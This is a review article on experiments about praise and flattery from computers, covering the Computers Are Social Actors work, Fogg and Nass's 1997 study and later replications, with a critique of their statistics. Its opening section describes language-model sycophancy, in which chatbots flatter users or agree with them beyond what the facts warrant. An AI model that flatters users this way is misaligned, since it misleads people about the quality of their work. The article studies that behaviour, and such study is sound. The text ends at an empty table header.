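# Flattery and praise from computers: effects on liking and judgment

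## What is flattery from a machine, and how is it studied?

Flattery from a machine is praise that a computer program gives a user regardless of what the user did. A quiz program that displays "Excellent work!" after every answer, right or wrong, flatters its users, and so does a chatbot that calls an ordinary school essay profound. Psychologists and communication researchers have run experiments on such praise since 1997, when a first study found that people liked a computer more for praising them even if they knew the praise was empty. The early experiments used plain text on a screen. Those of 2025 and 2026 mostly use chatbots built on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to write fluent replies. The research has gained some practical importance because these chatbots compliment users in everyday conversation.

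### Praise, agreement and validation

Praise is a positive evaluation of a person's qualities, work or performance, such as "That is a brilliant insight." Agreement ("You are right") adopts the other person's position, and emotional validation ("I understand why you feel that way") accepts a feeling as reasonable, but neither evaluates the person or their reasoning. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions and also classifies praise by whether it targets the person ("You're brilliant"), the process ("You thought through this carefully") or the outcome ("That's a strong argument").

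The boundaries of praise are slightly unclear. "That's correct" looks like plain agreement, but it also evaluates an answer, and Vennemeyer and colleagues count it as the faintest kind of praise. Two of them independently sorted 1,909 sentences into person, process, outcome or no praise. Their agreement was 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. So people can apply the definition fairly consistently, though they sometimes disagree.

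Agreement and praise can also occur separately. Suppose someone shows a chatbot a rather ordinary business plan and it replies, "This is one of the sharpest plans I have read, and I think it will lose money." The chatbot flatters the user while disagreeing with them about what matters most. A chatbot that replies "Yes, the answer is 85" agrees with the user without complimenting them. A chatbot test that only checks whether a model gives in on questions of fact would therefore miss the flattery in the reply about the business plan.

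Researchers use the word sycophancy for a language model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter users more than the facts or the situation warrant. Definitions differ in emphasis. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines it as validating, amplifying or too readily going along with a user's assertions, whether they concern facts, judgments or feelings. Social sycophancy is a narrower term for excessive affirmation of the user's actions, perspective or self-image, as distinct from agreement with a factual claim.

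Sycophantic praise is a still narrower category, which Vennemeyer and colleagues define as praise that exceeds what the user's contribution and expected ability warrant. For example, praising a child for working out 5 + 5 may be appropriate, but the same words to a mathematics professor would be sycophantic. Counting flattering adjectives is therefore not enough to identify it, because one must also know how good the work is and what to expect from the person. The definition also requires a judgment about how much praise is normal, which varies between cultures and settings. Vennemeyer and colleagues acknowledge this and call the measurement "inherently normative".

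### What "insincere" can mean for a program

Flattery ordinarily means insincere praise, and most scholarly definitions depend on the flatterer's motive. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023), a series of experiments on leaders who reward flatterers, defines it as compliments and praise, accurate or not, that someone uses to win another person's liking for personal gain. Vonk's encyclopedia entry, *Ingratiation*, applies the same test to favours. Helping a friend study for an exam is ingratiating if you hope to borrow the friend's car afterwards; otherwise it is simply helpful.

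That test is hard to apply to a program. A tutoring program of the 1990s that printed "Great job!" had no private opinion to misrepresent and nothing to gain. Du and colleagues argue similarly that language models lack intentions, social position and conscious goals. They attribute flattering replies to training data, optimisation objectives and design choices that favour agreement with users over accuracy. This explanation might be incomplete for the most capable models, but it would still be hard to check a compliment against what the model "really thought" of an essay.

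The working definition of flattery here is praise that is insincere or that takes no account of what the person did. When the praise comes from a program, the second criterion is by far the more important, because it can be checked.

To study flattery from computers, experimenters write praise in advance, have the computer display it whatever the user does, and then tell some of the users that this is how it works. Psychologists call such messages noncontingent feedback because they don't depend on the user's performance. The method lets experimenters separate the effect of the words from the effect of what users believe about them. If two people read the same compliment, one thinking that the program has assessed her answers and the other knowing that it hasn't, any difference in their reactions must come from that belief. A further group usually receives generic feedback, neutral messages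 that contain no evaluation, for comparison.

Telling users that a computer's praise is noncontingent reproduces only part of human flattery. A human flatterer's praise is typically unreliable, and the flatterer also wants something. Participants in the experiment learn that the praise is unreliable, but they have no reason to suspect the computer of an ulterior motive. Bystanders dislike human flatterers largely because of such motives, so it may be less surprising that people like a computer that flatters them than that they like a colleague whom they know to be flattering them. Chatbot users seem to be in a similar position to these participants. Vennemeyer and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that people generally do not see praise from AI as strategically motivated.

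### Flattery between people

Psychologists had studied human flattery, mostly under the heading of ingratiation, for more than thirty years before anyone tried it with a computer. Kacmar, Carlson and Bratton define ingratiation broadly as an attempt by individuals to increase their attractiveness in the eyes of others. Flattery is one tactic among several. Vonk also lists doing favours, showing interest, being loyal, smiling, and bringing up things one has in common with the target, and Rogers and colleagues add conforming to the other person's opinions. Flattery and opinion conformity are more or less the two kinds of behaviour that AI researchers now call sycophancy.

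The founding work on ingratiation is a 1964 book by the social psychologist Edward E. Jones. As Vonk summarises it, Jones held that people who ingratiate themselves typically want to be liked so that they can influence what someone else does, for example to get a date, a loan, a raise or a good grade. Typically, a person of lower status flatters one of higher status, and observers spot this easily because the flatterer's dependence on the target alerts them to a possible motive.

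The target is much slower to notice. Jones also thought flatterers are often unaware of their own insincerity. He called the resulting arrangement an "autistic conspiracy", using "autistic" in an older psychological sense to describe thinking that follows wishes more than facts. The flatterer wants something and the target likes hearing good things about himself, so both come away pleased and neither has much reason to question the flattery.

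Experimenters can measure this gap between targets and observers by having one group receive the flattery while another group watches the same episode happen to someone else. Rogers and colleagues studied observers in seven main studies and six supplementary ones, with 4,612 participants in all. Observers who saw a leader grant favours to a flatterer often concluded that the leader had naively fallen for the flattery, and they thought the leader less competent as a result. Someone else is usually present to notice when a boss is flattered, but Du and colleagues point out that people usually talk to chatbots alone, with no live bystander.

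In *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, Gordon (1996) used a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of the results of many studies, to measure the effects of ingratiation, which includes flattery. Ingratiation had a small positive effect on evaluations of the ingratiator's performance and a significantly stronger positive effect on liking.

Gordon also found that the effects varied a lot around the averages. They depended on the tactic, how transparent it was, and whether the ingratiator was addressing a superior, a subordinate or a peer. They also depended on whether the person judging was the target or an onlooker, the judge's gender, and the setting of the study. Transparency is especially relevant to computers because an experimenter who announces that a computer's praise is noncontingent makes it about as transparent as praise can be. If people still like the computer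 more after that announcement, it can't simply be because they failed to notice the flattery. Researchers have proposed several competing explanations, from gratified vanity to habit.

### Replacing a person with a computer

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, two communication researchers at Stanford University, had the idea of testing this on computers. In their 1996 book *The Media Equation*, they claim that people respond to computers, television and other media by the same social rules that they apply to one another. They call this claim the media equation, meaning that media equal real life. The associated research programme, called Computers Are Social Actors (CASA), repeats experiments from social psychology with a computer in place of one of the people.

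Their method has seven steps, and they use flattery as a running example:

1. Pick a finding from social science about how people respond to each other.
2. Find the place in the research report that states the rule. Here it is that people like to receive praise from others, even praise they haven't earned.
3. Cross out the other person and write in the computer. The rule becomes a prediction: people will like computers that flatter them.
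4. Look up how the original researchers tested the rule. In the flattery case they observed students whom a tutor had praised.
5. Make the same substitution in the procedure, so that a computer tutor takes over from the human one.
6. Run the experiment, and analyse the data by the standards of the original study.
7. Draw out the implications, for theory and for people who design software.

Griffin's textbook chapter on the theory, *The Media Equation*, reduces this procedure to three steps: take the finding, swap the words, and rerun the test. The full procedure is a method and not just an analogy because the prediction can fail at the sixth step.

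People tend to give a kinder answer to someone who asks "How am I doing?" than to a third party who asks the same thing about that person. Reeves and Nass tested whether people would be as polite to a computer. They brought twenty-two experienced computer users into the laboratory, one at a time, and sat each in front of a black-and-white monitor that displayed only text and buttons. The computer presented twenty facts about Americans, tested the participant on them, marked the test, and displayed a message stating that the computer had done a great job. Half of the participants then rated the computer's performance on that same machine, and the other half answered identical questions on a second machine across the room.

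Participants who stayed at the same machine rated it more favorably on twenty of the questionnaire's twenty-two adjectives, and their answers varied less, as one would expect if they were being polite. Afterwards, they all denied that they would ever change an evaluation to be polite to a computer. The pattern held when Reeves and Nass replaced the second computer with a paper questionnaire, and when they used recorded voices instead of text.

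The obvious objection is that the participants were being polite to the programmer. Reeves and Nass reply that nobody, when asked, reported thinking about a programmer. They add that unconscious thoughts of a programmer wouldn't explain the result either, because participants would have to imagine a different programmer for each machine, and those who used two machines assumed that one person had programmed both. The second reply is better, because the first relies on self-reports, and the rest of the book argues that people cannot report accurately on their social responses to media. It's not clear why the participants' denials about the programmer should count for more than their denials of politeness.

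The politeness study also had no group that dealt with a human tutor, so its comparison with people relies on earlier research, done elsewhere with other procedures. Such a design can show that a social rule has an effect in the same direction for computers as for people, but not that the effect is equally strong. The phrase "people treat computers like people" is easily read as a claim about strength.

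Gordon's meta-analysis suggests a more specific prediction than Reeves and Nass made. If people respond to praise from a computer just as they do to praise from a person, the praise should raise their liking for the computer more than their opinion of its performance.

### Liking, belief, acceptance and detection

That prediction only makes sense if researchers measure the two things separately, and studies of flattering machines measure at least four. Liking is how pleasant or socially attractive users find the machine, usually measured with rating scales. Belief is whether users think what the machine tells them is true, including what it says about them. Acceptance is whether they adopt its answer or suggestion, measured by watching what they do. Detection is whether they notice the flattery.

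Suppose a chatbot tells a student that her essay is brilliant. She might enjoy the compliment, like the chatbot for it, and change the ending as it suggested, yet still doubt that the essay is brilliant and never suspect that her classmates got the same compliment. She would be high on liking and acceptance, low on belief, and at zero on detection. Evidence about any one of these is rather weak evidence about the others, but people can easily mistake a finding that users like flattery for a finding that they are fooled by it.

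Comparisons between old and new experiments need to account for how people find out that praise is flattery. A participant who has been told by the experimenter that the praise does not depend on her performance has nothing to detect. Someone talking to a chatbot at home is not told this and has to judge from the flattering messages themselves.

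## What did the first experiment on computer flattery do and find?

B. J. Fogg, then a doctoral student at Stanford, and his supervisor Clifford Nass were the first to tell people that a computer's praise meant nothing and then measure how they felt about the computer. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) tested 41 participants to find out whether people are susceptible to flattery from computers and whether it has the same effects as flattery from humans. They concluded that both are true, at least in general terms, but the evidence is considerably better for the first claim than for the second.

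Nass and Yen (2010), in *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, a popular book written in Nass's voice, trace the idea to a meeting about a spell checker. Nass had proposed that the program compliment users for spelling difficult words correctly. An engineer asked sarcastically why it shouldn't also tell users that their spelling was improving when it was lousy. The lead designer took the suggestion seriously, and the team disagreed about whether people like flatterers.

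Nass asked other social scientists to study the question, but they told him nobody could do it rigorously. An actor can't give every participant the same compliment with the same facial expression and tone of voice, and participants would also react to the actor's age, sex and looks. A computer that displays text avoids these problems.

### The Animal Game

*The Effects of the Media Equation on Children* (Chiasson, 2004), a master's thesis modeled partly on this experiment, describes the procedure. Undergraduates who were used to computers each played twelve rounds of a guessing game called the Animal Game. The participant secretly thought of an animal, and the program displayed a series of yes/no questions about it and then guessed, usually wrongly. The program then asked the participant to type a question that would help it identify that animal next time. Someone thinking of a walrus might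 have typed "Does it have tusks?" The feedback that followed was about this suggestion.

There were three groups:

- **Sincere praise.** The experimenters told these participants several times beforehand that the feedback came from comparing their input with that of hundreds of other participants. The program then praised their suggestions.
- **Flattery.** The experimenters told these participants that the feedback was random and had nothing to do with what they typed. The program praised their suggestions in the same way.
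- **Generic feedback.** The program didn't evaluate these participants' suggestions. It simply asked them to begin the next round.

Nass and Yen quote a few of the compliments, including "ingenious", "highly insightful" and "clever". The program gave both the "sincere" praise group and the flattery group positive feedback whatever they typed, so the groups differed only in the cover story they were told.

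After the last round, the participants filled in a questionnaire with ten-point scales. They rated how capable, important and dominant they had felt during the game, and how well they had performed, including in comparison with other people. They also rated how enjoyable and creative the task was, how much they wanted to continue, and how insightful, intelligent and useful the computer was. Miura and Nittono, in *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection*, reused many of the questionnaire's items when they reran the experiment in Japan.

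The flattery group reported a better mood and better performance than the generic group, and rated both the interaction and the computer more favourably. Chiasson adds that praised and flattered participants felt more powerful and were more willing to keep working with the computer. The sincere-praise group responded much like the flattery group.

In their abstract, Fogg and Nass give the direction of these differences but not their size. Gordon's meta-analysis of human ingratiation suggests that praise should raise liking more than it raises opinions of the flatterer's performance, but this is hard to check without the sizes. According to Miura and Nittono's summary, both rose in the 1997 experiment.

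### How later accounts changed the story

In Nass and Yen's account, participants rated the flattering computer just as smart as the supposedly accurate one. They did so even though the experimenters had told them that the flattering computer's evaluation software hadn't been written yet and that its comments would be random in the meantime.

The book's version differs from the others. The computer picks the animal, the participant asks ten questions and makes a guess, and the program comments on the questions without revealing whether the guess was right. The participants are graduate students in computer science instead of undergraduates. Nass and Yen also say the study followed years of consulting work and include a 1998 job for Microsoft among the problems that led to it, although the article appeared in May 1997. Chiasson describes a game in which the participant picks the animal, as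 do Miura and Nittono, so the book is probably less reliable on the procedure. The finding about smartness is plausible because the questionnaire asked about the computer's intelligence, but it is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

Griffin's textbook chapter describes a different comparison, in which a computer arbitrarily praised some people and criticised others. The people it praised liked it more and found it more helpful. That would be a much less interesting result, because people might prefer a flattering computer to a critical one only because they dislike criticism. Fogg and Nass could claim that flattery improved people's opinion of the computer because they also had a group that received neither flattery nor criticism.

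However, the criticism Griffin mentions also appears in Chiasson's summary of the flattery chapter in Reeves and Nass's 1996 book. In that summary, some participants in the same kind of guessing game received criticism. Those who had learned that it was random dismissed it, while those who thought it was warranted felt worse about themselves and the computer. This sort of disclaimer therefore seems to have greatly reduced the effect of criticism, though it made little apparent difference to the effect of praise.

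### What an experiment with 41 people can show

Forty-one people in three groups comes to about 14 per group, which is very few for conclusions of this kind. The main problem is statistical power, the probability that an experiment will detect a difference that really exists. Researchers conventionally aim for at least 80%. With 14 people in each of two groups and the usual 5% threshold for significance, they would reach 80% only if the true difference between the groups were about 1.1 standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average.)

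A difference of 1.1 standard deviations is large. In Miura and Nittono's rerun, the standard deviations on the scales taken from the 1997 questionnaire ranged from about 1.4 to 2.4 points, so the difference would be roughly 1.5 to 2.6 points out of ten. The average flattered participant would have to rate the computer higher than about 86% of the generic group did. If flattery improved ratings by half a standard deviation, still a respectable effect in psychology, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in four.

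Low power makes the size of a difference found in an experiment untrustworthy, though it doesn't invalidate the difference itself. With groups this small, two averages must differ by nearly 0.8 standard deviations to count as significantly different. If the true effect were 0.5 standard deviations, every significant result would exaggerate it by more than half. Mood, self-rated performance and opinions of the computer all moved in the same direction, but these results are not really separate confirmations. The same few people gave all the ratings at one sitting, and someone in a good mood tends to rate everything a little higher.

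The evidence that flattery works as well as sincere praise is weaker, because it rests on finding no difference between the two groups. If their average ratings had been identical, the standard error of the difference would be √(1/14 + 1/14), or about 0.38 standard deviations, and the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −0.75 to +0.75. Even that result would be compatible with sincere praise being much more effective than flattery, or much less.

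If sincere praise raised liking by 1.2 standard deviations and knowing the praise was random halved that effect, the two groups would differ by 0.6 standard deviations. An experiment of this size would fail to detect that difference about two times in three. Fogg and Nass would probably have reported that the groups responded similarly, even though the disclaimer had removed half the effect.

The right way to support a claim of "no difference" is an equivalence test. Researchers decide in advance the largest difference they would consider negligible, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. With a limit of half a standard deviation, they would need about 70 people per group for an 80% chance of success, assuming the true difference is zero. A limit of 0.3 standard deviations would require about 190 per group.

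The comparison between flattery and generic feedback gives some support to the claim that people still respond to praise after learning that it is random. The stronger claim, that it makes no difference whether people think the praise is random, depends on the comparison between flattery and sincere praise, and 41 people are far too few to establish it.

Participants in the generic group typed in a question and got only a request to begin the next round, while the flattery group got a response to what they had written. Some of the difference between the groups might therefore come from being acknowledged at all, or from the slight rudeness of asking for help and then ignoring it. A group that read something like "Your question is now in the database" after each suggestion would have helped to separate the effect of praise from that of acknowledgement.

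### What participants knew and what they believed

Fogg and Nass write that the flattery participants "knew" the feedback did not depend on their performance. The experimenters told them so, but the participants may not have believed it or kept it in mind for all twelve rounds.

Some participants may have doubted that the program chose its feedback at random. According to Nass and Yen, it gave a compliment in every round. If it had really chosen at random between compliments and criticisms, the chance of ten compliments in a row would have been about 1 in 1,000. An attentive participant might have concluded, correctly, that the program praised everyone regardless of what they asked. Or she might have suspected that the experimenters were misleading her and that her questions really were good. Nothing in the game would have corrected her, since she saw no score and could hardly judge how useful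 her question about tusks would be to the program.

The higher self-ratings also need explaining, because someone who is certain that a compliment has nothing to do with her work has no reason to think she did better. Perhaps flattered participants half believed the praise, or perhaps it cheered them up and they judged themselves more generously. They filled in the questionnaire after the whole game, so we can't tell from it whether the better mood or the higher opinion of their work came first.

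In their rerun, Miura and Nittono told all participants beforehand that the computer's feedback was random, and asked them afterwards how far it had reflected their performance, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 10 (very much). The average answer was 4.92, but this is only weak evidence that the flattered participants believed the compliments, because the group that received no evaluative messages averaged 4.60, almost the same as the 4.71 of the group that received mostly praise. People who had seen no praise can't have been reporting a belief in it, so they may have been thinking of something else in the game or just picking a number near the middle of the scale.

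On the other side, Nass and Yen report that when the flattered participants were asked whether they had paid attention to the comments, all of them said no, and one added in writing that "only an idiot" would let such comments influence him. Nass and Yen infer that the participants consciously knew the praise was meaningless but unconsciously accepted it. The denials are consistent with that, but we would expect the same denials from people who had partly believed the praise and were embarrassed to admit it.

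The criticism groups in the 1996 book provide a better argument that the flattered participants knew about the disclaimer. If participants dismissed criticism because it was random, they had understood the disclaimer and could use it, which makes it less likely that the flattered participants had missed or forgotten it. This doesn't show that participants applied the disclaimer to praise, because people have an obvious motive to remember that feedback is random when it is unpleasant.

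### No human flatterer, and no behaviour

Like the politeness study, the flattery experiment had no group that interacted with a person. Fogg and Nass instead compared their results with effects "as described in the psychology literature", which come from other tasks, participants and kinds of flattery. Nass and Yen's book makes this comparison seem even weaker, because Nass recalls searching the same literature and finding no clear answer about flattery. His recollection is probably too harsh on the literature, given the decades of work on ingratiation, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of that literature.

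Fogg and Nass could have compared flattery from a computer with flattery that participants believed came from a person, by showing the same compliments to two further groups and telling them that someone in the next room was typing. Shechtman and Horowitz made a similar comparison in *Media Inequality in Conversation*. All their participants held a structured, typed conversation with a computer, but some believed their partner was a person and others knew it was a computer. The two groups behaved differently.

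Without that comparison, it is hard to accept Nass and Yen's further claim that the experiment gives a conservative estimate of how well flattery works between people. They reason that a computer is so obviously not a social being that anything that works for a computer must work even better for a person. They add that people can tell themselves a human flatterer is sincere, while the computer's comments were openly random. But people had no reason to suspect the Animal Game program of an ulterior motive, so its flattery might have been more welcome than a colleague's.

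All the results in Fogg and Nass's abstract are also self-reports. Participants rated the computer more highly on a questionnaire and said they would be willing to continue. The experiment measured liking and, to some extent, belief, through participants' ratings of their own performance. It didn't measure acceptance, because the computer never gave participants advice to follow or reject. It didn't test detection either, because the experimenters had announced the flattery in advance.

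Fogg and Nass did measure behaviour in another experiment that year, reported in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (1997). They found that people gave more help to a computer that had helped them than to a different computer, and that they worked longer and did better work. But that computer had been useful to them, and a compliment may not create the same sense of obligation.

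## Have later experiments found the same liking for computers that praise?

Later experiments have given mixed results. Praise from a computer often improves something, such as people's mood or their opinion of the program. But of the three research groups that reran the 1997 guessing game, two found that flattery did not change how much people liked the computer. The third found that flattery raised people's opinion of the computer, at least among adults, but it had no participants who knew the praise was empty. Other researchers compared praise with criticism, a comparison much more likely to favor praise.

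### Experienced and inexperienced users

Johnson, Gardner and Wiles (2004) used the Animal Game to test whether experience with computers changes how people respond to flattery. Johnson and Gardner (2007), in *The Media Equation and team formation*, mention an informal survey in which most computer users expected experienced users to be less susceptible to flattery. The reasoning was that someone who has used computers for years knows they are just tools.

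The opposite happened. Flattery improved experienced users' mood and raised their ratings of the computer's performance, and they tended to believe that the computer had told them the truth. Inexperienced users did not show these effects. Johnson and Gardner suggest this is because people who have done a task many times give it less conscious attention, and so are more likely to respond to a compliment out of habit.

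This supports Fogg and Nass, whose participants were all used to computers, on mood and on the computer's performance, but not on liking. According to Miura and Nittono's summary of the same experiment, liking for the computer did not change. Gordon's meta-analysis of ingratiation between people would lead us to expect the reverse.

The evidence that experience makes the difference is also fairly weak. Johnson and Gardner (2005), in *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction*, looked for a similar pattern in an experiment without flattery. Sixty students rated a text and ranked items by their usefulness for surviving in a desert. They then saw the computer's answers and could revise their own. Some worked alone, some belonged to a team of people, and some belonged to a team that included the computers. These arrangements made no significant difference across the whole sample. Johnson and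 Gardner then split the students into 28 with more computer experience and 32 with less, analysed each group separately, and found significant differences only among the experienced students.

This kind of analysis can't show that experience matters. An equally large effect in both groups can be significant in one and not the other, because chance has a big influence on small samples, and there were only about nine experienced students per condition. A better analysis would test whether the effect was larger among experienced students than among inexperienced ones. The flattery result is also an effect found in one group and not the other, so it deserves similar caution.

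The team results were also odd, because experienced students whose team included the computer followed its suggestions less than other experienced students did. Johnson and Gardner interpret this as the hostility people sometimes show towards an embarrassing member of their own group. That could be right, but if following the computer and resisting it both count as treating it like a person, it's hard to see what result would count against the theory.

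### Adults and children in Saskatoon

Chiasson had 33 university students and 39 children aged 10 to 12 play seven rounds of the Animal Game. Half received praise for every question they suggested, and the other half read only that the game was moving on to the next round. No group knew the praise was random, so her experiment tests the effect of praise in general rather than praise that people know to be empty.

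Chiasson's version avoids one weakness of the original, in which the program asked the generic group for help and then ignored them. Her participants saw the questions they had suggested appear in later rounds, so even those who received no praise could tell that the program had used them.

In Chiasson's study, the adults who received praise rated the computer 3.71 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.31 in the neutral group, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. They also had a somewhat higher opinion of themselves (3.77 against 3.40). But the two groups rated their own performance in the game about the same (3.19 against 3.01), whereas flattered participants in 1997 thought they had performed better.

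These figures are less certain than they look. Chiasson required a p-value of 0.01 or less for significance, which is stricter than the usual 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if praise had no effect.) The p-value for the adults' opinion of the computer was 0.02, so the result passes the usual test but not hers, though she counts it as support for her hypothesis. With 16 or 17 adults in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.5 standard deviations, so the true effect could be anything from trivial to very large.

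Chiasson's results provide no good evidence that praise affected children and adults differently, although she concludes that it did not affect the children. Children who received praise rated the computer 4.10, and those who didn't rated it 3.78. This 0.32-point gap was not significant on its own (p = 0.09), but it was nearly as large as the adults' gap of 0.40. She also tested directly whether the effect of praise on opinions of the computer differed between the two age groups, and found no significant difference (p = 0.76). Across all 72 participants, those who received praise rated the computer about a third of a point higher, with a p-value of about 0.01.

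The children also liked nearly everything, which may have left less room for praise to raise their ratings. Children in the neutral group rated the computer higher than the praised adults did.

Chiasson had expected praise to work better on a handheld computer than on a desktop, but the gap was smaller on handhelds for both age groups. Among adults it was 3.74 against 3.52. There were only about eight adults in each combination of device and feedback, and experiments that small easily produce apparent exceptions, so we can conclude very little about handhelds from this result.

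Some other evidence suggests that children respond to a computer's praise. In *Social Presence and Children*, Bracken and Lombard (2004) gave 42 children aged 8 to 10 either praise or neutral feedback and reported that such social responses to a computer can improve learning, as measured by recall and recognition. This is compatible with Chiasson's results because the study measured learning, perceived ability and motivation instead of liking, and a child might well try harder for a computer that praises her without liking it more.

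### Flattery that sounded like sarcasm

Miura and Nittono ran two experiments at Hiroshima University, and both cast doubt on the idea that people like a computer more for flattering them. In each, one group of students received flattery, another criticism, and a third no evaluative messages.

In the first, 72 students answered 25 trivia questions with two options each, such as whether Japan's national bird is the ibis or the pheasant. After 18 of the questions, the program displayed whether the answer was right, and the flattery and criticism groups also saw a message. In the flattery group, the program might tell participants after a right answer that few people got that question right, or after a wrong answer that it was surprising for someone like them to miss it. Miura and Nittono had adapted the quiz from Lee, who had found that flattery made a computer seem more socially attractive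 and trustworthy.

They found no such benefit. On a seven-point scale of friendliness, the flattering computer and the one that made no comments both averaged 4.03. The critical computer averaged 4.21, which was not significantly different. The flattering computer was also rated significantly lower than the one without comments on a set of traits such as being responsible, careful and sensible (3.52 against 4.11).

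Some flattered participants wrote afterwards that the feedback was hard to believe or had made them angry. Miura and Nittono suspect that they took it as sarcasm, and cite earlier research that people tend to hear sarcasm in exaggerated or very polite positive remarks. The quiz probably made this worse, because participants could see when they had answered wrongly, and a compliment at that moment is awkward. In the Animal Game, nobody can easily tell whether a suggested question is good. Flattery may work better on tasks where people have little idea how well they are doing.

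For the second experiment, Miura and Nittono therefore went back to the Animal Game and wrote shorter, plainer messages, such as a comment that the participant was quite good at making up questions. They told all 60 students that the feedback would be random. The flattery group received ten positive and two negative comments over the twelve rounds, and the criticism group received the reverse.

Flattery again made almost no difference to liking. The flattering computer averaged 4.61 for friendliness and the one without comments 4.58. This is fairly striking because the group without comments typed in questions and got no response at all, which should have helped the flattering computer by comparison. Flattered participants didn't rate their own performance significantly higher either (4.51 against 4.19 out of ten). They rated the computer's performance lower (3.43 against 4.31), a difference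 that wasn't significant but was in the opposite direction to Fogg and Nass's finding.

Flattered participants did feel calmer. They averaged 8.59 on a scale from 3 to 12 that combined feeling relaxed, composed and at ease, compared with 7.25 for those who received no comments. Miura and Nittono compared nineteen outcomes, but the difference in calmness is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The effect did not appear in the quiz experiment. Perhaps friendly comments soothe people working with a program that keeps guessing wrong, even if they don't make the program more likeable.

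The messages did not significantly change what participants did. In the quiz, flattered participants changed their answer at the computer's suggestion an average of 1.21 times out of seven, compared with 2.08 times in the group without comments. In the guessing game, flattered participants offered to enter data for an average of 4.65 additional animals, compared with 3.55 in the group without comments.

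These results count more strongly against the 1997 experiment if one expects a large effect. In that experiment, a difference had to reach nearly 0.8 standard deviations to be significant. Confidence intervals calculated from Miura and Nittono's averages exclude a gain in friendliness that large, with upper limits of about 0.6 standard deviations in the quiz and 0.7 in the guessing game. A smaller gain, of 0.3 or 0.4 standard deviations, would fit both experiments.

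There are other reasons for caution. In the quiz experiment, the friendliness ratings clustered around 4, the midpoint, perhaps because participants saw little point in calling a quiz program kind or unkind. In the guessing game, Miura and Nittono excluded ten of the 60 participants because some of their answers lay more than three standard deviations from the average. The reported averages are consistent with final groups of 17 flattered participants, 13 criticised ones and 20 who received no comments. If the groups started out equal, all ten excluded participants came from the two groups that received messages. The exclusions may therefore have removed some of the people whom the messages affected most.

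### Why the comparison with criticism misleads

Criticism had a much clearer effect than flattery in the second Hiroshima experiment. The critical computer averaged 3.69 for friendliness, significantly lower than the other two, although participants had been warned that its comments were random. In an earlier guessing-game experiment, described in Reeves and Nass's 1996 book, people who had received a similar warning dismissed criticism. The Hiroshima students apparently either gave the criticism some weight or dismissed it but still disliked the computer for being rude.

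This experiment also shows why the choice of comparison matters so much. Suppose researchers find that people like a praising computer more than a critical one. Either praise raised liking, or criticism lowered it, or both. The total difference is the sum of two parts:

(praise − criticism) = (praise − neutral) + (neutral − criticism)

In the Hiroshima guessing game, people rated the flattering computer 0.92 points friendlier than the critical one. Nearly all of that difference came from criticism, which lowered the rating by 0.89 points compared with no comments, while praise raised it by only 0.03. Without the group that got no comments, Miura and Nittono could easily have concluded that flattery works. A study that compares praise only with criticism can't separate the two effects, however many people take part.

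*Criticism or Praise?* (Bracken, Jeffres and Neuendorf, 2004) compared praise and criticism from a computer, using 134 people from a university communication course. They read 30 trivia facts on a computer and then answered multiple-choice questions about them. In the praise condition, the computer responded to right answers with messages such as "Wow! You are doing a fine job!" and to wrong answers with a request to try again. In the criticism condition, it responded to wrong answers with messages such as "No, what is wrong with you" and to right answers with only a neutral "OK". Half of the participants read the feedback on the screen, and the other half also heard it through headphones.

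People received praise only for right answers, so it was not flattery. The criticism condition also mixed criticism with neutral feedback, in proportions that depended on each participant's memory. Someone who made no mistakes would have seen nothing worse than "OK".

Participants rated the praising computer as nicer than the critical one, with averages of 2.99 and 2.61 on a nine-point scale, and the difference was significant. Both averages are well below the midpoint of 5, so even the people who received praise tended to disagree that the computer was, for example, warm or kind. Participants had moved to another computer before answering, so politeness towards the one they were rating would not have raised its scores.

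The difference also seems to come almost entirely from criticism that participants heard aloud, in which a voice asked what was wrong with them. With text alone, the average rating for niceness was 2.90 after praise and 2.98 after criticism. With a voice, it was 3.10 after praise and 1.94 after criticism. Bracken and colleagues mislabel some of these averages (they list spoken praise twice and spoken criticism not at all), but only this arrangement fits the overall figures they give. On this reading, praise on a screen did not make the computer seem any nicer than criticism on a screen did.

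Bracken and colleagues found that criticism had no significant overall effect on motivation, perceived ability or recall. These results give little support to the claim in their abstract that people who received criticism as text reported more motivation and ability and remembered more. Whether the feedback included a voice did significantly affect perceived ability and recall. People who only read the feedback recalled 10.83 facts on average, compared with 7.96 for those who also heard it, regardless of whether it was praise or criticism. The researchers note that the voice came after a short delay and may have seemed stilted.

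The combination of criticism and text stood out only for motivation, and that result was borderline significant (p = 0.05). Motivation averaged 2.86 with written criticism and 2.60 with written praise, a gap of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Written criticism differed more from spoken criticism, which averaged 2.16, so it would be more accurate to say that spoken criticism was demotivating than that written criticism was motivating.

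Praise might plausibly backfire by suggesting low expectations of the person praised. Bracken and colleagues cite experiments by Meyer in which people who saw a teacher praise a student for solving an easy problem concluded that the teacher thought the student had low ability. Criticism for failing at something easy suggested that the teacher had expected more. Bracken and colleagues infer that constant praise in educational software may be self-defeating because users may feel that the computer thinks they are stupid. Their own measure of perceived ability didn't show this effect, though it could well occur with some programs.

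Their data suggest more strongly that praise can make people respect a computer less. Among participants who only read the feedback, the praising computer averaged 2.18 for intelligence and the critical one 2.98. They also cite Amabile's similar finding about human reviewers, that readers thought the writer of a negative book review more intelligent but less likeable than the writer of a positive one. In the Hiroshima quiz, too, the flattering computer seemed less responsible and sensible than the one that made no comments. But experienced users in Johnson, Gardner and Wiles's study thought more highly of the flattering computer's performance, so this loss of respect is probably not general. It may depend on whether the praise seems deserved.

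The table below separates the results by comparison condition. Fogg and Nass reported in 1997 that people who knew the praise was random still liked the computer more and rated their own performance higher. None of the later experiments in the table found both effects in people who knew this. Chiasson's experiment is the most favourable to the 1997 result, but her participants were not told that the praise was random. The evidence modestly supports the claim that people think better of a computer that praises them, but support is much weaker for the claim that they still like it more when they know the praise is random.

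| Study | Comparison condition | Effect of praise on liking | Effect of praise on self-rated performance |
|---|---|---|---|
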